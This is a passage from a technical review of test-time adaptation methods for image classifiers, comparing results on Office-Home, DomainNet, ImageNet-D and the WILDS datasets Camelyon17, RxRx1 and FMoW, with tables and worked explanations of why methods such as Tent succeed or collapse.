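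| Experiment | Styles in training | Source model accuracy (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (points) | Tent, online (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, ResNet-50 | One | 59.8 | −0.5 | +1.9 |
| Zhao and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Probably one | 60.8 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025), ResNet-18 | Three | 62.0 | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, ResNet-50 | Three | 67.0 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

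The newer experiments, which tested one style at a time, found even smaller effects. Almost all of Tent's gain with the ResNet-50 came from clip art, where accuracy rose from 52.3% to 54.9%, while the other three styles changed by 0.3 points or less. T3A lost most of its advantage and gained only 0.8 points, probably because a classifier trained on three styles already has templates that fit a fourth fairly well, which leaves T3A less to correct.

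*FRET* (2025) repeated the test with different random seeds, apparently on the same networks, since the source scores match on every style. Tent gained 1.1 to 1.3 points with the ResNet-18 and 0.5 to 0.8 with the ResNet-50. The small gain is therefore repeatable, but these runs do not show how it varies between source models. On PACS, Tent gained 3.3 to 3.6 points with a ResNet-18 in the same paper.

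Results vary more between benchmarks for methods that update all the weights. CoTTA trains the network to match a slowly changing copy of itself and occasionally restores some of the original weights. It gained 0.7 points in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues but lost 13.7 in TTAB. MEMO reduced the error to 37.6% in TTAB when Zhao and colleagues reset the model after every batch. When they kept the updates from one batch to the next, the error reached 91.3%, even with tuning on the test labels. Random guessing among 65 classes would give 98.5%. MEMO lowers the entropy of the average prediction for an image's altered copies but has no term that keeps predictions spread across the classes, so a drift towards a few classes can probably grow from batch to batch.

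### What offline methods extract from the same images

NRC had the highest average in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, 69.6%, just ahead of SHOT at 69.4%. NRC improved on the source model on every pair, by 3.9 to 13.6 points. Both methods used the same source model and unlabelled images as Tent, so the images contain much more usable information than one pass of Tent extracts.

Images with similar features tend to belong to the same class, even when a new style has moved them to the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. NRC relies on this. It stores the features and predictions of the test images, finds each image's nearest neighbours, and trains the network to predict the same class for an image as for its neighbours. It measures agreement by multiplying the image's and a neighbour's probabilities for each class and adding up the products.

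Suppose the network gives a drawing of a bucket a probability of 0.45 for "mug" and 0.40 for "bucket", while the drawing's neighbours average 0.20 and 0.70. Agreement with the neighbours would be 0.20 if all the probability were on "mug" and 0.70 if it were all on "bucket". Training therefore moves the prediction towards "bucket", whereas entropy minimization on this image alone would favour "mug".

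A single batch offers little of this information. If the 65 classes are equally common, each image in a batch of 64 shares its class with only about one other on average, while a whole style has between 37 and 68 images per class. T3A is a partial exception among the online methods because it keeps the features of earlier images, which may contribute to its lead. But neighbours help only if the features still group images by class. On ImageNet-C, where the source model was mostly wrong, NRC reached just 32.1%, hardly more than batch-norm adaptation.

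Offline methods differ from online ones in both the number of passes they make over the test data and their training objective. To separate the effects of these two differences, Yu and colleagues ran the online methods for ten passes.

| Method | One pass (%) | Ten passes (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 61.7 | 62.8 | +1.1 |
| T3A | 63.8 | 64.8 | +1.0 |
| CoTTA | 60.5 | 61.3 | +0.8 |
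| EATA | 60.7 | 61.2 | +0.5 |
| SAR | 60.3 | 59.9 | −0.4 |

Extra passes explain only 1.1 points of the 7.9-point gap between online Tent and NRC. The other 6.8 points come from the combination of a different objective and more trainable weights, because NRC updates all the weights and Tent updates only the scale and shift parameters. Updating all the weights does not seem to be enough by itself, as CoTTA also does this and reached only 61.3% after ten passes. Not every offline objective works well either. PLUE, which uses neighbours to correct pseudo-labels, averaged 64.5%, slightly less than T3A with ten passes.

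Zhao and colleagues also ran SHOT online, which allows a second comparison. It lowered the error to 35.5%, a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 1.6 for Tent in the same benchmark. Offline, in the benchmark of Yu and colleagues, SHOT gained 9.6 points and Tent 3.0. A better objective thus helps within one pass, but most of SHOT's advantage appears only offline. The online version also lacked the class centres that offline SHOT computes from the whole test set, which are an important part of the method. Instead, it accepted a pseudo-label when the model's confidence exceeded 0.9.

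In TTAB, most of online SHOT's gain on Office-Home came from fitting each batch separately rather than from carrying updates from batch to batch. With a reset after every batch, SHOT had an error of 35.9%, only 0.4 points worse than without resets. On PACS, the same comparison gave a difference of 4.2 points.

Newer offline methods use far more computation than ten passes require. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) trains on Office-Home for 15,000 steps with batches of 32, equivalent to 108 to 198 passes over one style. With training this long, it is hard to decide when to stop, because choosing the best point would require test labels. *Dual-Stream Semantic Guidance with Prototype Anchor Calibration for Source-Fully-Free Adaptation* (2026) therefore reports accuracy after the last pass, averaged over three random seeds.

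Accuracy has also risen well beyond NRC's 69.6%. *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026) reports an average of 84.0% on Office-Home, compared with 83.1% for the earlier method DIFO. But DIFO learns from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, as well as from the unlabelled test images. Its 13.5-point lead over NRC therefore comes partly from knowledge that was in neither the source model nor the test images.

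## DomainNet, with many classes in up to six styles

DomainNet is by far the largest of the style datasets. Four of its six styles resemble those of PACS and Office-Home: clip art, paintings, sketches and photographs (labeled "real"). The other two are infographics, where the object appears among text and charts, and Quickdraw, which consists of rough doodles. Batch-norm adaptation gives a small average benefit on DomainNet, compared with none on Office-Home. Entropy minimization also helps on most styles, but it made some strong models much worse on infographics.

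### Four versions of the dataset

Researchers use DomainNet in several versions, and a score on one is weak evidence about a score on another. The full dataset has about 600,000 images in 345 classes, according to *Selection, Ensemble, and Adaptation* (2024). DomainNet-126 keeps 126 classes and four styles. ImageNet-D, which Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) introduced in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, keeps all six styles but only the 164 classes that overlap with ImageNet.

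| Version | Classes | Styles | Usual source model | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DomainNet | 345 | 6 | Trained on other DomainNet styles, or CLIP | Accuracy |
| DomainNet-126 | 126 | 4 | Trained on one DomainNet style | Accuracy |
| ImageNet-D | 164 | 6 | Trained on ImageNet | Error |
| ImageNet-D109 | 109 | 5 (no Quickdraw) | Trained on ImageNet | Error |

DomainNet-126 and ImageNet-D differ mainly in the source model. For DomainNet-126, the model has been trained on the benchmark's own classes, using images in one of the styles. For ImageNet-D, it has not been trained on any DomainNet images and chooses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Rusak and colleagues therefore mapped the 164 DomainNet classes to 463 ImageNet classes. Any of ImageNet's 39 bird species counts as correct for a picture of a bird, and any of its 132 dog breeds for a picture of a dog. A prediction that matches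 none of the 164 classes always counts as an error.

The mapping makes the task easier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9% with the original labels, but 12.1% on the classes that map to ImageNet-D. Its error on DomainNet's photographs is 40.1%, which is 28 points above the fairest baseline of 12.1%, even though photographs are the style closest to its training data.

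Results on DomainNet-126 are not always comparable with each other either. Many papers average over all 12 pairs of a training and a test style, but *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses only seven. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives the model clip art, paintings and sketches in one long sequence, with no signal when the style changes.

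### DomainNet-126

Yu and colleagues tested DomainNet-126 in the same way as Office-Home, with a ResNet-50 trained on one style. The source models averaged 56.7% accuracy. Batch-norm adaptation raised this to 59.0% and T3A to 61.3%, the best result of any online method. The best offline method, AdaContrast, reached 69.2%. AdaContrast takes its pseudo-labels from a vote among the most similar test images. It also uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images.

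The published table seems to swap the labels for two training styles, real and sketch. It lists a source accuracy of 60.0% for real to sketch and 47.8% for sketch to real, whereas *COSMO* (2026) reports 46.4% and 59.5% for a similar ResNet-50. The two pairs with paintings as the test style also match *COSMO* only after a swap, while the two with clip art match about equally well either way. The table below assumes that the swap affects all six pairs.

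| Training → test style | Source model (%) | Batch-norm adaptation (points) | Tent, ten passes (points) | T3A (points) | AdaContrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art → painting | 49.1 | +2.7 | +2.1 | +6.3 | +10.8 |
| Clip art → real | 62.0 | +2.7 | −4.8 | +7.2 | +10.9 |
| Clip art → sketch | 50.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| Painting → clip art | 56.7 | −1.3 | +1.8 | +3.8 | +13.9 |
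| Painting → real | 74.9 | −1.2 | −5.0 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| Painting → sketch | 48.2 | +6.3 | +7.4 | +5.4 | +18.1 |
| Sketch → clip art | 58.3 | +3.7 | +4.6 | +5.8 | +15.0 |
| Sketch → painting | 53.0 | +8.7 | +3.9 | +5.8 | +13.7 |
| Sketch → real | 60.0 | +7.5 | −1.3 | +7.3 | +15.2 |
| Real → clip art | 57.2 | −2.5 | +1.7 | +1.9 | +15.6 |
| Real → painting | 62.7 | +0.1 | +3.0 | +1.1 | +8.0 |
| Real → sketch | 47.8 | −0.2 | +5.3 | +1.9 | +14.5 |
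| Average | 56.7 | +2.3 | +1.7 | +4.6 | +12.5 |

Networks trained on sketches account for almost three quarters of the total gain from batch-norm adaptation. They gained 6.6 points on average, and their accuracy on photographs rose from 60.0% to 67.5%. A likely reason is that sketches are mostly dark lines on a white background, so the stored means and variances fit colour images badly. The other nine pairs gained only 0.8 points on average, and the networks trained on photographs lost 0.9. That loss depends on the swap for clip art. With the published labels for those two pairs, the networks trained on photographs would have gained 1.2 points.

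The result for photographs doesn't fit so well with PACS, where a network trained only on photographs gained a great deal. But PACS has only 1,670 photographs, while DomainNet-126 has 70,358, which probably cover a much wider range of colours and textures. The size of the training set doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because on Office-Home the networks trained on the smallest set lost the most, whereas on DomainNet-126 only those trained on the largest set lost on average.

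T3A, which keeps the stored statistics, improved all 12 pairs. Its gains were smallest for the networks trained on photographs, at 1.1 to 1.9 points. AdaContrast gained 8.0 to 15.6 points with the same networks, so adapting to the test images can improve them much more than the simple methods did.

### Too many updates with Tent

Yu and colleagues found that extra passes over the data did not help Tent on this dataset. After ten passes, its average accuracy was 58.4%, slightly below that of batch-norm adaptation alone. Tent compared less favorably on styles with larger test sets. After ten passes, it scored 2.7 points above batch-norm adaptation on clip art (18,703 images) and 2.4 above on sketches (24,582), but 0.8 below on paintings (31,502) and 6.7 below on photographs (70,358).

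Styles with more images get more updates. With batches of 64, ten passes make about 2,900 updates on the clip art and about 11,000 on the photographs. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes the danger as error accumulation, in which early updates based on wrong predictions make later predictions worse, and these drive further updates. With only four styles, we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of style, but Tent would be unlikely to fail on photographs for any other reason, since the source models were generally most accurate on them.

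CoTTA also updates the model throughout, but its accuracy rose from 61.0% after one pass to 66.3% after ten, while T3A's fell from 61.3% to 60.4%. CoTTA's slowly changing copy of the network and its restored weights both limit the damage from a bad update. On Office-Home, where each style has at most 4,439 images, the same ten passes added only 0.8 points.

### Offline results up to 2026

Newer results on DomainNet-126 come mostly from offline methods. *COSMO* compares several of them on all 12 pairs, starting from a ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 54.7%.

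| Method | Year | Learns from CLIP | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOT | 2020 | No | 68.1 |
| NRC | 2021 | No | 67.5 |
| AdaContrast | 2022 | No | 65.4 |
| TPDS | 2024 | No | 67.1 |
| DIFO | 2024 | Yes | 80.0 |
| ProDe | 2025 | Yes | 83.9 |
| VSFOT | 2026 | Yes | 82.6 |
| COSMO | 2026 | Yes | 85.1 |

AdaContrast scored 3.8 points lower here than in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, while NRC scored 1.7 points higher (67.5% against 65.8%), so the two methods swap ranks. Differences of two or three points between offline methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

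Among the methods that use only the source model and the test images, the one from 2024 did not improve on SHOT from 2020. The large gain came from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, which reached 80.2% without any adaptation. That is 12 points above SHOT and slightly above DIFO. COSMO scored 4.9 points higher than CLIP by combining CLIP's predictions with those of the source model, and its final model is still a ResNet-50.

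### ImageNet-D and mean domain error

The styles of ImageNet-D differ so much in difficulty that Rusak and colleagues summarize results with the mean domain error. For each style, they divide the model's error by the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network from 2012, and then average the ratios:

mean domain error = 100 · (1/6) · Σ E(model, style) / E(AlexNet, style), summed over the six styles

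AlexNet's error on photographs is 54.9%, so a ResNet-50 with an error of 40.1% gets a ratio of 0.73. On Quickdraw, AlexNet's error is 99.7%, so a model with an error of 99.2% gets 0.99. A value of 100, or a ratio of 1, means a model is about as bad as AlexNet. Because each error is divided by AlexNet's, a change of one point on photographs affects the result almost twice as much as one on Quickdraw.

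The table gives the errors of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues adapted it to each style separately, and for entropy minimization they made one pass over the images. They chose the settings using corrupted ImageNet images.

| Error (%) | Source model | Batch-norm adaptation | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 76.0 | 70.2 | 65.1 |
| Infographics | 89.6 | 88.2 | 85.8 |
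| Painting | 65.1 | 63.5 | 59.2 |
| Quickdraw | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.5 |
| Real | 40.1 | 41.1 | 38.4 |
| Sketch | 82.0 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Mean domain error, as published | 88.2 | 80.2 | 77.3 |
| Mean domain error, recalculated | 88.2 | 85.9 | 82.4 |

Batch-norm adaptation reduced error most on clip art (by 5.8 points) and slightly increased it on photographs. Entropy minimization improved on the source model for every style, with the largest gain again on clip art (10.9 points). On Quickdraw, the model still failed almost completely with every method.

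The published averages for the two adapted models do not match the errors reported for each style. The paper's formula and AlexNet errors give 85.9 for batch-norm adaptation and 82.4 for entropy minimization. These are improvements of 2.3 and 5.8 points over the source model, compared with 8.0 and 10.9 in the published figures. The source model's average agrees with the formula, so the mistake is probably in the adapted models' averages.

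Either way, the gains are much smaller than on artificial corruption. The mean corruption error on ImageNet-C also divides by AlexNet's errors. Batch-norm adaptation lowered it from 76.7 to 62.2 for the same ResNet-50, and entropy minimization lowered it to 51.6.

Adaptation also helped a network that had already been trained to be more robust. Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 trained on images heavily altered with DeepAugment and AugMix. Before adaptation, its error on sketches was 75.2%, lower than the standard network's. Entropy minimization reduced it by 11.6 points, compared with 6.2 for the standard network. On paintings, the robust network improved less than the standard one (4.0 points against 5.9).

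### A stronger model that fails on infographics

The strongest model in the experiment was EfficientNet-L2, which has 480 million parameters, about 18 times as many as a ResNet-50. Its training used 300 million additional images, and its error on ordinary ImageNet photographs is 11.6%. Entropy minimization barely changed its mean domain error, from 67.2 to 66.8, but greatly changed its errors on individual styles.

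| Error (%) | Source model | Entropy minimization | Robust pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 45.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Infographics | 77.9 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Painting | 42.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Quickdraw | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Real | 29.2 | 28.7 | 27.9 |
| Sketch | 56.4 | 48.0 | 51.5 |
| Mean domain error | 67.2 | 66.8 | 67.2 |

The improvements on clip art and sketches lowered the mean domain error by 2.6 points, and the damage on infographics raised it by 2.3. The mean therefore barely changed, even though the model lost more than half of its correct answers on infographics after adaptation.

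Rusak and colleagues suspect that the predictions on infographics and Quickdraw were too poor to learn from. A small example shows how such predictions can make a model worse. Suppose a batch contains ten infographics about bicycles and the model chooses between only two answers, "website" and "bicycle". Let p be the probability of "website" and z = log(p / (1 − p)) the difference between the two scores. Entropy minimization then pushes z by an amount proportional to

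z · p · (1 − p)

For eight of the images, p is 0.60, so the model is wrong, and each pushes z up by 0.097. For the other two, p is 0.45, so the model is right, and each pushes z down by 0.050. The images share their scale and shift parameters. If the update moves z by the same amount for all ten, the total push is 0.78 towards "website" and 0.10 towards "bicycle", so z rises. Once it has risen by 0.21, the last two images are wrong as well. The error has then gone from 80% to 100%, even though the average entropy, which the method is designed to reduce, has fallen. If each image had its own parameters, the eight wrong answers would still become more confident, but the two right ones would stay right.

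This can happen only if the errors tend to share the same wrong answer. If the eight wrong images had eight different wrong answers, their pushes would not add up in the same way. Errors on ImageNet-D do tend to share answers. Rusak and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 often labelled infographics as "website", clip art and paintings as "comic book", and sketches as "envelope". On infographics, 74.6% of its predictions fell outside the 164 classes that could be correct.

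The method in the last column of the table is meant to tolerate wrong labels. It trains on pseudo-labels with the loss (1 − p^q) / q, where p is now the probability of the pseudo-label and q is 0.8. Compared with the usual loss, −log p, this multiplies each image's influence by p^q. A pseudo-label with a probability of 0.2 has 0.28 times its usual influence, and one with a probability of 0.9 has 0.92 times. The loss therefore reduces the effect of low-confidence mistakes but barely reduces the effect of confident ones. On infographics, the EfficientNet ended up even worse than with entropy minimization.

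Low initial accuracy still does not fully explain the failure. The standard ResNet-50 classified only 10.4% of the infographics correctly, less than half the EfficientNet's 22.1%, but entropy minimization improved its accuracy by 3.8 points. The ResNet-50's error rates on clip art and sketches were also 76% or higher, and its accuracy on those styles improved even more. The EfficientNet's mistakes may have been more confident or more alike, or its learning rate may have been too high for infographics. The only published breakdown of predictions covers the ResNet-50, so it cannot show which explanation is correct.

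ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs selected because a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies them. Training on robust pseudo-labels raised the network's accuracy from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

### Damage that spreads to easier styles

A failure on one style can also ruin performance on the next. *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (2023) used ImageNet-D109, which keeps only the 109 classes with exactly one ImageNet equivalent. The model was adapted to the five styles in alphabetical order, without a reset between them. The source models included a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. The ViT-B/16 has no batch normalization, so Tent updates only the scale and shift parameters of its other normalization layers.

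| Error (%) | Clip art | Infographics | Painting | Real | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 source model | 64.2 | 81.0 | 51.5 | 24.2 | 73.2 | 58.8 |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 55.7 | 80.1 | 50.1 | 25.1 | 64.8 | 55.1 |
| with Tent | 53.5 | 78.1 | 47.9 | 24.8 | 60.3 | 52.9 |
| ViT-B/16 source model | 57.5 | 75.9 | 45.1 | 22.0 | 67.5 | 53.6 |
| with Tent | 58.1 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.5 | 99.2 | 84.0 |
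| with ROID | 46.2 | 68.2 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 50.2 | 45.0 |

The transformer's collapse began on infographics, where its error rose by 10.6 points. When it later reached the photographs, its error was 94.5%, compared with 22% for the source model. As on ImageNet-D, the weaker network did not collapse. The ResNet-50 went through the same sequence and improved on every style except photographs, even though it started with a higher error on infographics.

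ROID, the method proposed in the same paper, prevents the collapse mainly in two ways. It gives less weight to predictions that resemble the recent average:

diversity weight = 1 − cosine similarity between the prediction and the average of recent predictions

Suppose recent predictions average 0.8 for "website" and 0.1 for each of two other classes. A new image with predicted probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gets a diversity weight of 0.005, whereas one with 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 gets 0.82. ROID combines this weight with one for confidence, and ignores images whose diversity weight is below average. In the bicycle example, the eight "website" predictions would lose most of their influence.

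After each update, ROID also moves the model's parameters 1% of the way back to their original values. Without new updates, 100 such steps would undo about 63% of any change.

ROID reduced the transformer's error on infographics by 7.7 points, to 68.2%. The source model had misclassified three quarters of the images in this style, so adaptation can help even when most of the initial predictions are wrong. EATA, which had done worse than Tent on Office-Home, also avoided the collapse on DomainNet and reduced the transformer's average error to 47.4%.

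Quickdraw, the doodle style, remains difficult for newer models. *Ramen* (2026) reports results on the full DomainNet for CLIP with a ViT-B/32, in a stream that mixes all six styles. Without adaptation, CLIP classified 81.0% of the photographs correctly but only 12.8% of the doodles. Tent raised the average accuracy over all styles from 54.0% to 55.7%, barely above the 55.6% of a second baseline, Ensemble, and left Quickdraw at 13.0%. WATT-S, another adaptation method, reached 17.0% on Quickdraw and averaged 55.5%.

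## Camelyon17, RxRx1 and FMoW, three WILDS datasets in one experiment

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet group images by visual style, whereas Camelyon17 groups them by hospital, RxRx1 by laboratory experiment, and FMoW by year and world region. In 2021, Rusak and colleagues applied the same adaptation methods to these three WILDS datasets. Batch-norm adaptation raised accuracy by 24.9 percentage points on Camelyon17, barely changed it on RxRx1 and lowered it by 1.1 points on FMoW.

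### Three tasks from WILDS

Koh and colleagues built WILDS with specialists from each dataset's field. Its ten datasets cover text, computer code and molecules as well as images. They included a dataset only if the shift between its domains clearly lowered a standard model's performance and the data split matched a realistic use. They left out several candidates because the shift lowered performance only slightly. They also published trained networks for each dataset, so research groups can adapt the same source models.

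Camelyon17 consists of patches, 96 pixels wide, from microscope slides of lymph nodes. The model must decide whether the central part of a patch contains tumour tissue. The patches come from 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, a fourth supplies the validation data for choosing settings, and the fifth supplies the test data. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth for testing because its patches look the most different. In every set, half of the patches contain tumour.

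RxRx1 contains fluorescence microscope images of human cells. The company Recursion treated the cells with short RNA molecules, each of which reduces the activity of a particular gene. The model must identify which of 1,139 treatments, including no treatment, the cells received. Recursion ran the experiment 51 times, each time with one of four cell types. Each run is a domain, because small differences in temperature, humidity or chemical concentrations between runs change how the cells look. The test set contains 14 runs that are not in the training data.

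FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building or land use. The original collection has 523,846 images, and WILDS uses 141,696 of them with labels. The test images come from later years than the training images, but from the same five world regions.

To estimate how much the shift lowers performance, Koh and colleagues also trained networks with some labelled images from the test domains. For Camelyon17, they added one of the ten test slides to the training data. For RxRx1, they replaced part of the training data with images from the test runs, and for FMoW, they replaced part of it with images from later years.

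| Dataset and metric | Standard training (%) | With labelled images from the test domains (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 71.0 | 82.9 | +11.9 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 29.9 | 39.8 | +9.9 |
| FMoW, accuracy over all regions | 53.0 | 57.4 | +4.4 |
| FMoW, accuracy in the worst region | 32.3 | 48.6 | +16.3 |

All three datasets therefore leave room for improvement. Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain of each training image to make a network more robust, but none beat standard training on the test set of any of these datasets.

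### The same methods on all three datasets

Rusak and colleagues used one published network per dataset as the source model, a DenseNet-121 each for Camelyon17 and FMoW and a ResNet-50 for RxRx1. They compared batch-norm adaptation, entropy minimization and the robust pseudo-labels they had also used on ImageNet-D. For the last two methods, they tried five learning rates and up to ten passes over the data. They chose the settings by accuracy on the validation set, which comes from domains found in neither the training nor the test set. Unlike in the TTAB benchmark, the test labels did not influence the settings.

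They also measured accuracy on new images from the training domains ("familiar" in the table).

| Accuracy (%) | Familiar domains | Validation domains | Test domains | Change on test domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 source model | 81.4 | 88.7 | 63.1 | |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 97.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 | +24.9 |
| with entropy minimization | 97.6 | 92.7 | 91.6 | +28.5 |
| with robust pseudo-labels | 97.6 | 93.0 | 91.0 | +27.9 |
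| RxRx1 source model | 35.9 | 19.1 | 29.7 | |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 35.0 | 19.1 | 29.4 | −0.3 |
| with entropy minimization | 34.8 | 19.2 | 29.4 | −0.3 |
| with robust pseudo-labels | 34.8 | 19.2 | 29.4 | −0.3 |
| FMoW source model | 60.5 | 59.2 | 52.9 | |
| with batch-norm adaptation | 59.9 | 57.6 | 51.8 | −1.1 |
| with entropy minimization | 59.9 | 58.5 | 52.2 | −0.7 |
| with robust pseudo-labels | 59.8 | 58.6 | 52.1 | −0.8 |

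Entropy minimization and robust pseudo-labels performed about the same on every dataset. Most of the gain on Camelyon17 came from the new batch-norm statistics, and the gradient updates added 3.0 to 3.6 points. First trials on iWildCam and on PovertyMap, a WILDS dataset for estimating wealth from satellite images, also brought no improvement. Rusak and colleagues suspect that adaptation failed on the datasets other than Camelyon17 because their test data mix many domains.

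### Why new statistics suit a new hospital

Pathologists stain tissue to make cells visible, and hospitals differ in how strongly they stain it and how they scan the slides. According to Koh and colleagues, earlier research identified staining as the main difference between the hospitals in Camelyon17. Batch normalization can remove much of this kind of difference.

Suppose the new hospital's stain and scanner change every pixel value x to a·x + b, with the same positive a and the same b in all images. The first layer of the network computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. A sum that used to be u becomes a·u + c, where c is b times the sum of the weights. The mean of the channel changes from μ to a·μ + c and its standard deviation from σ to a·σ. Normalizing with the new statistics gives

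[(a·u + c) − (a·μ + c)] / (a·σ) = (u − μ) / σ

This is the value the network would have computed without the change, so all later layers also receive their usual input. For example, if a is 1.5 and c is 2, three patches that produce the values 4, 6 and 8 with the old stain produce 8, 11 and 14 with the new one.

| | First patch | Second patch | Third patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old stain, old statistics | −1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
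| New stain, old statistics | 1.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| New stain, new statistics | −1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

With the old statistics, the next layer receives similar values for the palest patch from the new hospital and the darkest patch from the old ones. In reality, a stain affects red, green and blue differently, and the tissue also varies, so the correction is only approximate.

Experiments by Zhang, Shen and colleagues in 2022 support this explanation. They tried several ways of adapting the model with 20 labelled patches from the test hospital, ten of each class. Retraining only the last layer gave 70.5% accuracy, compared with 70.3% for the source model. Replacing the stored means and variances with those of the same 20 patches raised accuracy to 90.2%. The errors therefore come mostly from shifted features rather than a poorly placed boundary between the classes. Very few images are needed to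 measure the shift. Ten patches were enough to reach 87.8%, although two gave only 72.9%. A difference that affects all of a hospital's images in the same way would produce this pattern, since each patch contributes many positions to the statistics.

### Ten source models for Camelyon17

Koh and colleagues trained ten public Camelyon17 networks with identical settings but different random seeds, and accuracy on the test hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. They therefore ask for ten training runs in any Camelyon17 submission and three for other datasets. Rusak and colleagues used only one of the public networks, whose accuracy was 63.1%, 7.2 points below the average.

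Zhang, Shen and colleagues adapted all ten, with batches of 128 and the same default settings as on PACS.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Change in mean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.3 | 6.4 | |
| Batch-norm adaptation | 89.9 | 1.5 | +19.6 |
| Tent with SGD | 91.4 | 0.9 | +21.1 |
| Tent with Adam | 64.1 | 12.2 | −6.2 |

These results confirm that batch-norm adaptation has a large benefit and give a better estimate of its size. Adaptation also made the networks much more alike, so they had differed mainly in how well their stored statistics happened to suit the fifth hospital.

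The single network that Rusak and colleagues used probably had another problem. It correctly classified only 81.4% of the patches from its own training hospitals, while the ten networks averaged 93.2%. Batch-norm adaptation raised the single network's accuracy to 97.8%, even though the patches came from the same slides as the training data and had no new stain to correct. The network's stored averages evidently matched its features poorly. This can happen when the weights are still changing quickly at the end of training, because the averages then partly reflect older features.

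The gain on the validation hospital was only 2.2 points, which fits this explanation. Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on that hospital was highest, which favours stored statistics that happen to suit it. Some of the 24.9-point gain on the test hospital therefore probably came from correcting faulty averages. Such corrections can explain less of the 19.6-point gain for all ten networks, since most of them already worked well on their own hospitals.

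Even the lower estimate is large compared with the improvement from using labels. Batch-norm adaptation reached 89.9% without any labels, whereas Koh and colleagues reached 82.9% by adding a whole labelled slide from the test hospital to the training data. Zhang, Shen and colleagues' method learns from a few labelled images how to weight old and new statistics. It reached 76.6% with one labelled patch per class, 88.3% with five and 90.2% with ten. Tent with SGD was slightly more accurate than all of these.

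Tent with Adam did worse than no adaptation, although Adam had been the better of the two optimizers on PACS. One difference is the number of updates, since a pass over the 85,054 test patches takes 665 batches and the largest style in PACS takes 31. Adam also takes larger steps when gradients are small. If a parameter's gradient stays near 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.001, Adam moves the parameter by about 0.001 per update, while SGD without momentum moves it by about 0.00001. The momentum that Zhang, Shen and colleagues used with SGD narrows this gap but doesn't close it. A network that assigns every patch to one class would score 50% here, so a mean of 64.1% with a wide spread suggests that several of the ten networks came close to this collapse. Zhang, Shen and colleagues observed such a collapse on VisDA, where the source model learns from computer-generated images and is tested on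 photographs.

Camelyon17 is also unusually well suited to adaptation. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) suggests that the success of earlier methods may depend on three conditions: test images that all have the same type of shift, adaptation on whole batches, and equally common classes. The Camelyon17 test set meets all three. The classes are equally common only because Koh and colleagues discarded most of the normal tissue. On real slides, tumour patches are usually much rarer, and a batch from a single slide might contain none.

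The same paper recommends networks with group or layer normalization, which compute their statistics within each image, not across the batch. These networks have no stored averages to replace, so the method that worked best on Camelyon17 cannot help them. It may also be less necessary, because these networks already scale each image by its own statistics.

### RxRx1, where nothing changed

On RxRx1, all three methods lowered test accuracy from 29.7% to 29.4%. This 0.3-point drop is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (0.4 points), so it amounts to no effect. About 70% of the source model's predictions were wrong, which left entropy minimization and pseudo-labels little reliable information to learn from. Batch-norm adaptation does not use the predictions, so their poor quality cannot explain why it also did not help.

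Batch-norm adaptation reduced accuracy more on familiar runs of the experiment, by 0.9 points, than on new runs. Images from familiar runs had no shift to correct, so this drop is an estimate of the harm from replacing the stored statistics alone. On new runs, the replacement may have corrected enough of the shift to offset most of that harm. This reading is tentative because it rests on a single network and differences below one point.

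Koh and colleagues note that differences between laboratory runs often act through the same biology as the treatments, a problem that stained slides do not have. For example, a more concentrated growth medium makes cells multiply, and so does a treatment that makes growth genes more active, so a network can't tell from the density of the cells which of these happened. The effect of a run may also differ between treatments and cell types, whereas the correction for a stain works because it is the same for all patches.

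The images contain enough information for much better results. In a public competition on the original data, the best teams reached almost perfect accuracy on the same test runs. They had larger images with six colour channels, of which WILDS keeps three, and they combined two images of each sample. They also had labels for the control samples on each plate, which the top teams used to start training on pseudo-labels. Some of the remaining accuracy came from the experiment's design, because nearly every treatment occurs once per run and a program can therefore match images to treatments one to one. Koh and colleagues advise against this shortcut because it does not make the network itself better at handling new runs.

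A laboratory always knows which treatment its control samples received, so each new run includes a few images that are already labelled, which test-time adaptation by definition does not use.

### FMoW and accuracy in the worst region

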